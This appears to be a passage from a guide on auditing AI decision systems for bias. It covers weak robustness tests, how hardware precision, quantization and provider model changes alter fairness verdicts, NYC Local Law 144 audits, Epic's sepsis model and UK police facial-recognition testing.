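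Weak tests agree with each other because they fail for the same reason. A gradient-based search follows a slope computed from the classifier's scores to find a small change to an image that causes an error. Some classifiers are so confident that the computer rounds this slope to zero. The search then stops at once, and the test counts the image as robust even if a small change would cause an error. Running the test again produces the same zero slope and the same count. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on another classifier by dividing its internal scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions. The slope was no longer zero, and the same search found many more failures.

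AutoAttack has since become the standard test on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum, and a defence can pass it and still fail a test designed for that defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes how to check the test itself by slightly modifying a classifier so that every image is certain to have a change that fools it, then running the developer's test on the modified version. A competent search should find those changes, but for 11 of 13 published defences, the original test did not.

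Before accepting a vendor's report that rewording résumés changes only 2% of decisions, an auditor could add a deliberate fault to a copy of the software, such as a ten-point penalty for any résumé that contains the word "responsible", and run the vendor's test on that copy. If the percentage of changed decisions stays about the same, the vendor's rewordings seldom add or remove that word, and the test would probably miss a real fault of the same kind.

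## How software, hardware and model updates change a repeated test

An auditor who runs the developer's model on the developer's data, with the same threshold, can still get different decisions. The auditor's computer may do the arithmetic differently, the provider of a rented model may have changed it, or the auditor may have had to retrain the model. Differences in arithmetic usually change a few decisions, while retraining can change several per cent of them.

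### Why the same model can score one person differently

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions for each case, and different processors and programs do them in different orders.

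The number format can also change the results of a repeated test. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. TF32, a faster mode on NVIDIA processors, rounds numbers to about three digits before multiplying them. Companies that serve large models often compress them to 16 or 8 bits per number, which saves memory and time.

These effects shift each score slightly. Let $s$ be a person's score in a reference run, $\delta$ the shift in another run, and $t$ the threshold, with everyone at or above $t$ selected. The decision changes exactly when

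$$s \ge t > s+\delta \quad \text{or} \quad s < t \le s+\delta$$

A shift of $\delta$ can change a decision only if the score $s$ is within $|\delta|$ of the threshold $t$, or $|s-t| \le |\delta|$. With a threshold of 0.5, a shift of −0.0002 lowers a score of 0.5001 to 0.4999 and changes a selection to a rejection. The same shift does not change the decision for someone who scored 0.51.

If 10,000 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, shifts of 0.0002 in random directions would change the outcome for about two of the four people close enough to the cut-off to be affected. Shifts of 0.02 would change it for about 200 of 400. The gains and losses would mostly cancel out in the selection rate. But if every score rose by 0.02, 200 people would gain a place and nobody would lose one, raising the selection rate by two percentage points.

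### The same weights on different processors

Erzheng Zhang and Agnes Chu measured these effects in *Same Model, Different People*. They used public records for four tasks: classifying people's income, classifying their employment status, approving mortgages, and flagging diabetes patients likely to return to hospital within 30 days. They tested three conventional models (logistic regression, a small neural network and decision trees) and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion weights. They kept the records and thresholds fixed and used processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple, among others.

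With strict 32-bit arithmetic, the smaller language model made the same 204,204 decisions on three different graphics processors as it did with 64-bit arithmetic. Every configuration run twice gave the same decisions both times. The differences in the table, all measured on one type of NVIDIA processor, therefore come from the configuration, not chance.

| Configuration of the 4-billion-weight model | Decisions changed, of 204,204 | Processor cost per million decisions |
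|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32 | 41 | $9.81 |
| 16-bit, research software | 586 | $5.63 |
| 16-bit, serving software | 448 | $12.93 |
| 8-bit, serving software | 3,654 | $12.40 |

These figures are for set-ups that Zhang and Chu did not optimise, but they show why few companies would choose strict 32-bit arithmetic. Some companies may not know which arithmetic they are using, because TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime, two common programs for running models, turn TF32 on by default on recent NVIDIA processors. A model stored in 32-bit numbers may therefore run at lower precision.

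TF32 changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA processor and 39 on another, but only 22 people were affected on both. These changes are not random, though. Zhang and Chu trained new versions of the neural network and predicted which decisions would change before running the networks. At the planned thresholds, they were right about every record on an Apple processor and two NVIDIA ones. On an NVIDIA processor they had not studied before, the prediction failed for one of the four networks, apparently because the hardware rounded numbers at fewer steps than they had assumed.

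Changing only the arithmetic did not change any verdict in the planned, unweighted tests. A later check used survey weights, which make the sample represent California's population. In that check, one gap moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one processor and 0.0503 on another. The limit was 0.05, so the verdict changed, but a gap that close to the limit could cross it for almost any reason.

Some models are less sensitive to changes in arithmetic. Predictions from logistic regression and decision trees never flipped when nothing else changed. Many bedside risk tools just add small whole numbers, which is exact even in a 16-bit format.

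### When a compressed model passes and the original fails

Compression had larger effects, most clearly on the larger language model's classification of employment status for 20,000 people. The table shows the two gaps between men and women in these classifications. Zhang and Chu set a limit of 0.05 for each.

| Configuration of the 24-billion-weight model | Selected | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
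|---|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit (reference) | 44.7% | 0.0567 | 0.0515 |
| 16-bit, serving software | 46.1% | 0.0516 | 0.0464 |
| 8-bit, serving software | 54.4% | 0.0417 | 0.0394 |
| 8-bit, cut-off moved to select 44.7% | 44.7% | 0.0541 | 0.0481 |

The reference failed both tests, and the 8-bit version passed both. The 8-bit version raised 84% of the scores, so 2,044 of its 2,156 changed decisions turned a rejection into a selection, and women gained more than men. When Zhang and Chu moved the cut-off to select as many people as the reference did, the 8-bit version failed demographic parity. It still passed equalized odds, but the interval for the change in the equalized-odds gap included zero. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from selecting more people, much as the lender's gaps shrank when it lowered its cut-off. Zhang and Chu conclude that the audit result depends on the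 configuration, and they do not claim that 8-bit arithmetic is fairer.

No configuration changed whether any of the models passed or failed the four-fifths rule. In this example, if about half of the people were women, the impact ratio would have risen from roughly 0.88 to 0.93, both well above 0.8. Zhang and Chu set the 0.05 limit themselves as a diagnostic threshold, and it has no legal standing.

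They also caution that the 8-bit version ran on different software from the reference, so precision may not explain the whole difference. With survey weights, the reference already passed the equalized-odds test. The reference's sampling interval for demographic parity ran from 0.043 to 0.070, so it was already unclear from the sample whether the model met the limit. The same uncertainty applied to every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the planned thresholds. They found one exception at a threshold they added later, where the smaller model's reference failed equalized odds with a gap of 0.074 (interval 0.065 to 0.081) but its 8-bit version passed with 0.046.

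The effect of compression also depends on how the customer uses the scores. With a fixed cut-off, the 8-bit version of the smaller model changed 822 of 19,938 hospital-readmission decisions. If the hospital instead had room for only the top 10% of patients, compression would have replaced 232 patient stays in the programme with 232 others. These counts measure how sensitive the decisions are to compression, but they are not evidence that patients would be harmed, because this model predicted readmission little better than chance.

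Auditors need to distinguish a change of processor from a change of model format. If a result met or missed its criterion by a wide margin, repeating the test on a new processor probably won't change that outcome. But if the vendor tested the full model and its customers use a compressed version, the auditor needs to test the compressed version.

### Declaring the configurations before scoring

Zhang and Chu propose a protocol for reporting these effects:

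1. Before scoring, the auditor lists the configurations to test. They include the deployed one, a strict 32-bit one and a 64-bit reference. For a very large model, the reference can be strict 32-bit arithmetic checked against 64-bit on a sample. The auditor also fixes the groups, the tests and the treatment of scores exactly on the threshold.
2. The auditor checks that each run uses the intended arithmetic, by reading back the settings and running a small calculation with a known answer.
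3. The auditor scores every record at least twice in each configuration.
4. The auditor counts the changed decisions and reports the lowest and highest value of each measure across all runs. Zhang and Chu call this range the stability interval.
5. A verdict is "numerically robust" if every run gives it, and "contract-dependent" otherwise. The auditor reports separately whether the sampling interval settles it.
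6. If a verdict depends on the configuration, the auditor either tests the deployed configuration or specifies the configuration more tightly, and says which.

In the employment example, the stability interval for the demographic-parity gap runs from about 0.042 to 0.057. This interval shows how much the gap varies when different machines process data on the same 20,000 people, but not how much it would vary if other people were sampled.

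The auditor draws up the list of configurations because a developer could include only those that pass. The main weakness of Zhang and Chu's protocol is that it requires more detail than auditors can usually get. Even Zhang and Chu's own records don't meet this standard, because they did not note the version of every low-level software library. When another company hosts the model, the auditor usually cannot verify the configuration at all, and the protocol requires the auditor to state this in the report.

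### Recomputing figures and collecting new decisions

With a hosted model, "reproducible" can mean that someone can recompute the figures from saved answers (recalculation) or ask the model again and get the same answers (re-performance). Morla and colleagues distinguish the two in AgentFairBench, their test of hiring, lending and triage decisions. Anyone can recompute their figures exactly from the saved decisions without contacting a model. Asking the hosted models again may not produce the same decisions, because the software the researchers used gave no control over the models' randomness. Their August 2026 records also list only each model's tier, not its exact version.

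Even with the randomness setting at zero, three identical requests to a model that they ran themselves produced two different decisions. A likely reason is that processors handle requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added. An applicant's score may then depend slightly on whose requests arrive at the same moment. Zhang and Chu avoided most of this by fixing the batches. When they let the serving software set the batches, a third run of the larger model changed four decisions but no verdicts.

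Recomputing is still worth doing. An earlier version of Morla and colleagues' paper reported a near-significant difference ($p$ = 0.063) in how often a model requested more information about different groups. The analysis code had kept only the last of several repeated answers, discarding two-thirds of that model's data. With all the answers included, the difference disappeared.

AgentFairBench labels each published result as verified by a private rerun, recomputed from saved answers, or reported only by the submitter. All the results in the paper, including the authors' own, have the lowest label. Audit reports could use similar labels, because readers may otherwise assume that "reproduced" means the auditor ran the model.

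### One model name, a year apart

A provider can also change a model it hosts. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same bias test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers. Each model read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name and university. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah.

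Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Customers would expect a dated version to stay the same. The table gives some of the model's results as the difference in the average amount invested, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Effect on the amount, GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
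|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name, compared with White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. The nine effects that Facchini measured differed significantly as a group between the two years ($p$ = 0.005). No single effect differed significantly after Facchini corrected for the nine comparisons and allowed for the small number of names, so the evidence that the overall pattern changed is stronger than the evidence that any one effect in the table did. The comparison for French names, for instance, uses six French names and six American ones.

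The prompts were identical to the last character, so the test itself cannot have been the cause. It is less clear what changed at OpenAI. According to its documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect a model's output. But Facchini did not record in 2025 which model OpenAI reported using, so it is also possible that the company replaced the model without announcing it.

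Ordinary variation between runs is another possible explanation. The October results for GPT-4.1 are close to the September 2026 ones, which suggests the model is fairly steady over five weeks, but one repeat is weak evidence. Other models were less steady. The elite-university effect in OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks, and it had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini interprets this as instability rather than a change by the provider. An auditor who ran the test only once at each date could not have distinguished instability from a provider's change.

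### What carries over to a successor

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available because Google and Mistral had retired theirs and the platform Facchini used had withdrawn DeepSeek's from its standard service. Facchini therefore compared all four with their successors. The overall pattern of effects differed significantly between the older and newer models in every pair.

DeepSeek's case shows how an old metric can mislead. The old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,400 more than the other founders it funded. With the new model, the gap in funding rates widened to 33 points, while the gap in amounts narrowed to €9,400. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the gap had shrunk by about two-thirds. When unfunded founders are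 included as receiving zero, the gap in amounts grew from €31,400 to €75,100.

The DeepSeek, Google and Mistral comparisons also span a year, so Facchini cannot separate the effect of the new model from anything else that changed. Whatever the cause, a company that switched to the new model and kept the old audit would have had the wrong figures.

Some of the bias persisted. Elite universities raised the average amount in all 16 runs of the baseline pitch, and in 35 of 36 combinations when six models read six different pitches. Facchini argues from this that a whole class of models can share a bias even though the evidence for it applies to a single model, and that auditors should test successive models as a class. That could help them decide what to look for, but they would still need to test the current model against a numerical criterion, because the size of the effect changed even where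 its direction did not. Facchini also chose the elite-university effect partly because it was large and common to all the models, and wrote the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. Less stable effects, such as the one for French names, might not persist from one model to the next.

*The Moving Target* reports 180 evaluations of open-source chat models on tests related to trustworthiness, covering three successive generations of four model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Scores changed from one generation to the next by much more than expected from chance. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's score applies to its successor.

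### Providers decide when the evidence expires

New York City's yearly audits assume that a hiring tool stays much the same for a year. Facchini compared that assumption with the policies of the five providers and of Together AI, the platform that hosted DeepSeek's models. OpenAI and Mistral state that they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave three months for the models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice, Together AI two to three weeks, and Google no fixed period for stable versions. None of the standard contracts that Facchini read promised that a particular model would stay the same, though large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

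Requests to a retired model produce an error message, but requests redirected to another model may not. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog. The elite-university effect was 0.41 in the older model and 0.61 in the newer one. A company that kept using the old name would have had a different model without changing anything itself.

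Providers can also change the software around a model. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. An auditor who compared only version names, or even weights, would have missed the change. It is not known whether the filter affected any decisions about people.

### Rebuilding the model from its training data

Sometimes an auditor has the training data and code but not the trained model, and has to rebuild it. Because training depends partly on chance, the result is a different model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied how much models disagree when each learns from a different sample of the same training data. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two such models make the same decision about a person. If $B$ models include $B_1$ that select the person and $B_0$ that do not,

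$$\text{self-consistency} = 1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

If eight of ten models favour a decision and two oppose it, the probability that two models picked at random from the ten agree is 1 − 32/90 = 0.64. If the models split five to five, the probability is 0.44, and the decision depends on which model the developer happened to keep. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes some decisions as effectively arbitrary. The proposed remedy is to combine many models and make no automatic decision when they disagree too much.

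Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the variation in fairness results to the order of the training examples. The last examples used in training strongly affected accuracy for each group. Predictions were also less certain for groups with few examples. Uncertain scores tend to be close to the threshold, so a small change in the model flips more of the resulting decisions.

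In a more recent comparison, Zhang and Chu retrained their small neural network with a new random seed. This changed 9,014 of 204,204 decisions (4.4%), while switching the original network to TF32 had changed five. Six of 60 verdicts changed, though none of the six was a pass or fail against the 0.05 limit or the four-fifths rule. Gaps moved by up to 0.059 and impact ratios by up to 0.11. They retrained the network only once, so other seeds might have a larger or smaller effect.

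A deployed model's selection rates describe the decisions it made, so they are correct whatever another model would have decided. For an audit of one deployed model, Cooper and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that arbitrariness is so common that it is arguably unreasonable to give fairness and accuracy figures much value in practice. Their objection is much stronger against a claim about a training method, such as "our process produces fair models", because a single trained model is only one sample of what the method produces.

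Random variation in training limits what an auditor can prove by rebuilding a model. If the developer reported an impact ratio of 0.85 and the rebuilt model gives 0.78, the developer's figure may still be right. The auditor could train the model 20 times and see whether 0.85 falls within the range of results. If it lies far outside, the developer's data, code or figure needs explaining. If it lies inside, the auditor has learned that the method can produce a model with that ratio, but has not tested the model in use.

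### What to record

An auditor cannot recover most of these details later, so the record has to start with the first run.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | The version requested, the version named in each response, any fingerprint the provider returns, and a hash of the weights if the auditor has them |
| Inputs | The complete text or data sent for each case, with a hash |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning level, safety filters and any defaults left unchanged |
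| Execution configuration | Number formats, processor, driver, software and library versions, and batch settings |
| Decision rule | The threshold, the treatment of ties, and how to read an answer in the wrong format |
| Outputs | Every raw response, with its time and run number |
| Analysis | The code, random seeds, group definitions and weights |
| Training, if the auditor rebuilt the model | The data, their order, the code, the seeds and the hardware |

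In Facchini's study, the saved prompts made it possible to rule out a change in the test, but the cause of the change in results remained unclear because the model identifiers from 2025 were missing.

The way the decision rule treats scores exactly on the threshold needs recording, because 16-bit arithmetic leaves fewer possible scores, so more people land there. When Zhang and Chu counted these ties as rejections instead of selections, the number of decisions that one 16-bit configuration changed on the income task rose from 176 to 241. The raw answers are also worth keeping. Facchini had 251 answers in the wrong format. In one run they were concentrated in certain hours and among certain kinds of founder, so deleting them would have removed some groups more than others. The effect on the results turned out to be small, but Facchini could check that only because the raw answers were still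 there.

### When to test again

Yearly retesting is not enough on its own, because a model can change the day after an audit. Facchini recommends testing again when a provider announces a retirement or a redirect, or when the fingerprint in its responses changes. For models that a company runs itself, Zhang and Chu would reopen the audit after any change to the processor, driver, software, number format or batch settings. Retraining the model or changing the prompt or threshold should also reopen the audit.

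An auditor can reopen an audit without repeating all of it. Under Zhang and Chu's protocol, the auditor scores the original audit records again in the new configuration, and the old result stands if the decisions and verdicts are the same. This takes little work for a model on the company's own machines. A hosted model's answers vary even without a configuration change, so the auditor would have to compare the changes with a tolerance set from repeated runs.

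An unannounced change won't prompt a new test, so the company also has to check for such changes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about language models in political debate, recommends asking them the same questions daily or weekly to detect undisclosed changes. A company that screens applicants could regularly rerun a fixed set of past cases. With 100 cases, it would have a 13% chance of missing an update that alters 2% of decisions, so a larger set is safer. The set should include matched cases that differ only in a name, because an update could change how the model treats one group while leaving most decisions unchanged.

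Deciding when such a monitor should raise an alarm is harder than running it. Roy and colleagues tested an alarm for changes in the equalized-odds gap on synthetic patients. Its misses and false alarms depended far more on which random set of patients it monitored than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set did not work reliably on another. A company should therefore set the threshold using its own system's history. An alarm justifies repeating the bias test but does not by itself show that the system has become less fair.

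## What audits do in practice and what independent testing has added

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies which figures a bias audit of a hiring tool must report, but it does not require the auditor to run the tool. Outsiders who tested medical and policing systems on their own data found problems that such figures would not have revealed.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Under the city's rules, auditors are independent if they can exercise objective and impartial judgement. People do not qualify if they helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, if they work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or if they have a direct or material indirect financial interest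 in either. Being paid for the audit does not disqualify an auditor, so companies choose and pay their own auditors.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group scoring above the whole sample's median if the tool scores them. In both cases the auditor also reports impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

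The median is a poor substitute for a real cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The published audit would show only the impact ratio at the median, which is 240/260 = 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 30/70 = 0.43.

The auditor normally recalculates results from historical data, which are records of real applicants whom the tool has already assessed. These records can come from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead, and the summary must explain where the test data came from.

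### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditing organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register, and it found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so that figure does not measure how many companies break it.

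| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports that used historical data | 75% |
| Reports that used test data | 16% |
| Reports that did not make the type of data clear | 9% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits that lacked sex or race for some applicants | 83% |

The ratios above 1 should not exist, because the rules divide by the highest rate. Some of them arose because auditors had left the highest-scoring group out of the comparison. All the ratios below 0.8 involved race, alone or combined with sex.

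In one audit that used test data, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator. About half the scores in any large group will then be above the median, so the impact ratio will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

The law permits audits to pool data from several employers, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, for example, all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to draw on the same analyses.

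Gerchick and colleagues also calculated how much missing data could matter. If the tool selected $s$ of the $n$ people known to belong to a group, and $x$ applicants did not state a group, that group's true selection rate lies within

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 people in a group, the most-selected group has a selection rate of 0.50, and another 50 applicants stated no group. The published ratio is 0.80, but if all 50 belonged to the first group, the ratio could range from 0.53 if none of them were selected to 1.20 if all were. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8.

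Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this percentage rests on an extreme assumption, that all the missing people belong to the same group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also report how the people without labels fared. In the example, if the tool selected 20 of those 50 people, the limits narrow to 0.62 and 1.00. The vendor already has that number, so reporting it would take almost no effort.

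### What an assurance opinion covers

Some auditors go further than the law requires and carry out an assurance engagement, in which they gather evidence and give an opinion on whether something meets stated criteria. An auditor giving *reasonable assurance* has enough evidence to say that it does, while one giving *limited assurance* does less work and says only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Auditors who find a serious problem can qualify the opinion or give an adverse one, and those who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give one.

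BABL AI's audit of Eightfold shows how an audit opinion can rest on a test the auditor did not run. BABL AI relied on inspection, interviews and observation, so the "pass" means that Eightfold's evidence met BABL AI's criteria. It does not mean that BABL AI reproduced the model's scores, or that the model is fair for a customer who has changed its settings.

It is hard to establish whether such firms ever re-run a client's tests. BABL AI may sometimes do so, since its list of procedures is incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues found that Local Law 144 reports did not typically state how much access the auditor had, so nobody can count the re-runs from the public record. The clearest published example of a re-run is the 2020 pymetrics audit, in which academics re-ran one model. Auditors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to each report that states what they ran themselves.

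The obvious objection to these audits is that the audited company pays for them. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "opinion shopping", where a company looks for a lenient auditor. They also found an auditor that graded tools as having passed, including tools with no demographic data for most applicants, and found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This suggests leniency but doesn't prove it, because a company that fails can decline to publish the audit.

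Companies pay their financial auditors too, but a regulator licenses and inspects those auditors. Local Law 144 does not provide for similar oversight of bias auditors. A company that pays in advance, as pymetrics did, can't threaten to withhold the fee, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Re-performance helps because it leaves records that a second auditor can check much more easily than the first auditor's judgement about an interview.

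### A repeated compliance check

The law also depends on the city noticing when companies ignore it. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined this in *Enforcement of Local Law 144 – Automated Employment Decision Tools* (December 2025). The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI carries out Local Law 144 audits itself.)

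The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Their review made 13 recommendations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints among the reasons. The city promised improvements.

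The reviewers repeated a compliance check, looking at whether companies had met duties such as publishing their audits. They did not run a hiring tool, so the 17 cases are not evidence that 17 tools were biased. The Comptroller described the cases only as potential violations, and they do not necessarily involve 17 different companies.

Even so, the review shows why repeating a check on the same cases is useful. If the Comptroller had picked 32 other companies and found 17 problems, the department could have replied that those companies were worse. Because both reviews covered the same companies, the likely explanation is that the department missed problems, though some websites may have changed between the two reviews.

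### Epic's sepsis model in a Michigan hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes patient-record software, supplied hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. The company had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and random scoring would have an AUC of 0.5.

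Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the University of Michigan's own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They took 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and compared the model's scores before the onset of sepsis with what happened. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

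| | Developed sepsis | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. It did, however, flag 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. The point about the threshold is fair for the false alarms, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, though it would also have missed more cases. The choice of threshold does not explain the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold.

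Timing is a better explanation for the difference. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the model again, also on Michigan patients. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A model can look accurate because it picks up signs that staff have already begun to treat the patient. Epic's published range falls between the first two figures, so it could have been correct for Epic's method and still have been of little use to hospitals in judging how well the model gives early warning.

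In 2022, the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe the later version. If each hospital trains its own copy, a good result in Michigan is also weaker evidence about a hospital in Texas, which would have to test its own copy.

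### The UK police's facial-recognition system

British police use the Police National Database to search for a suspect's face among about 19 million custody photographs. The search software comes from the company Cognitec, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) described facial recognition as a way to identify suspects "more quickly and accurately".

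The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the design was as follows:

1. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, with known sex, age and ethnicity. The images included custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies.
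2. They built a reference database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.
3. They ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's own portrait was in the database, to see whether the software found it.
4. They ran 3,914 searches in which it was not, so that any match was a false positive.

With no minimum similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That supports the claim of accuracy, at least for good photographs. The false positives depended on the threshold, the similarity score two faces must reach before the software reports a match.

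| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

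At 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for White women, a figure the press reported. The difference is real, but the multiple is unreliable because the White women's rate probably reflects a single search. At 0.70, the multiple is only about five, although the gap is 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80.

The people at risk are those in the database, who could become suspects because they resemble someone else. NPL estimated the ethnicity and sex of those wrongly matched if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top matches, but they account for only about 1% of arrests in these groups, according to NPL's figures. White men would make up 29% of the wrong matches and account for 69% of the arrests.

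### What the operator knew and how it replied

The Home Office responded that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It would not say which threshold the police use, but it said the right person appears in over 99% of searches at that threshold. Based on NPL's results, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities are large, so the "limited set of circumstances" seems to include ordinary use.

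The Home Office already knew part of this finding. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that its own 2022 tests had found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. NPL's test confirmed the operator's unfavourable result and measured it using known ethnicities and a controlled database.

Independent testing also did not lead quickly to disclosure. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, dates the first NPL findings to March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The public saw the report in December 2025. The data-protection regulator, the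 ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

NPL had no stake in the software, but the Home Office had bought it, commissioned the work and published the results. An auditor's independence is of little use to the public if the client decides when to publish the findings. A contract could set a publication date before testing starts.

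The Home Office's main defence was that a trained user and an investigating officer check every match. NPL deliberately left human checks out of its test, so its figures neither support nor undermine that defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate later examined the checks and found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied on one too heavily. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, Wilding and Boffey note, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

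### When independent testing confirms a choice

The Home Office had already chosen a replacement from Idemia, partly on the basis of its own tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and database. Across a range of thresholds, the software found the right person every time and produced no false positives for any group. Of these cases, this comes closest to an outside test confirming the first tester's results, but it is not a re-performance because NPL did not repeat the Home Office's tests.

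A perfect score can also mean that the test was too easy. The group included 60 Black women. If 5% of Black women were prone to false matches, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. NPL also counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, a rule that is easier to satisfy with a small sample.

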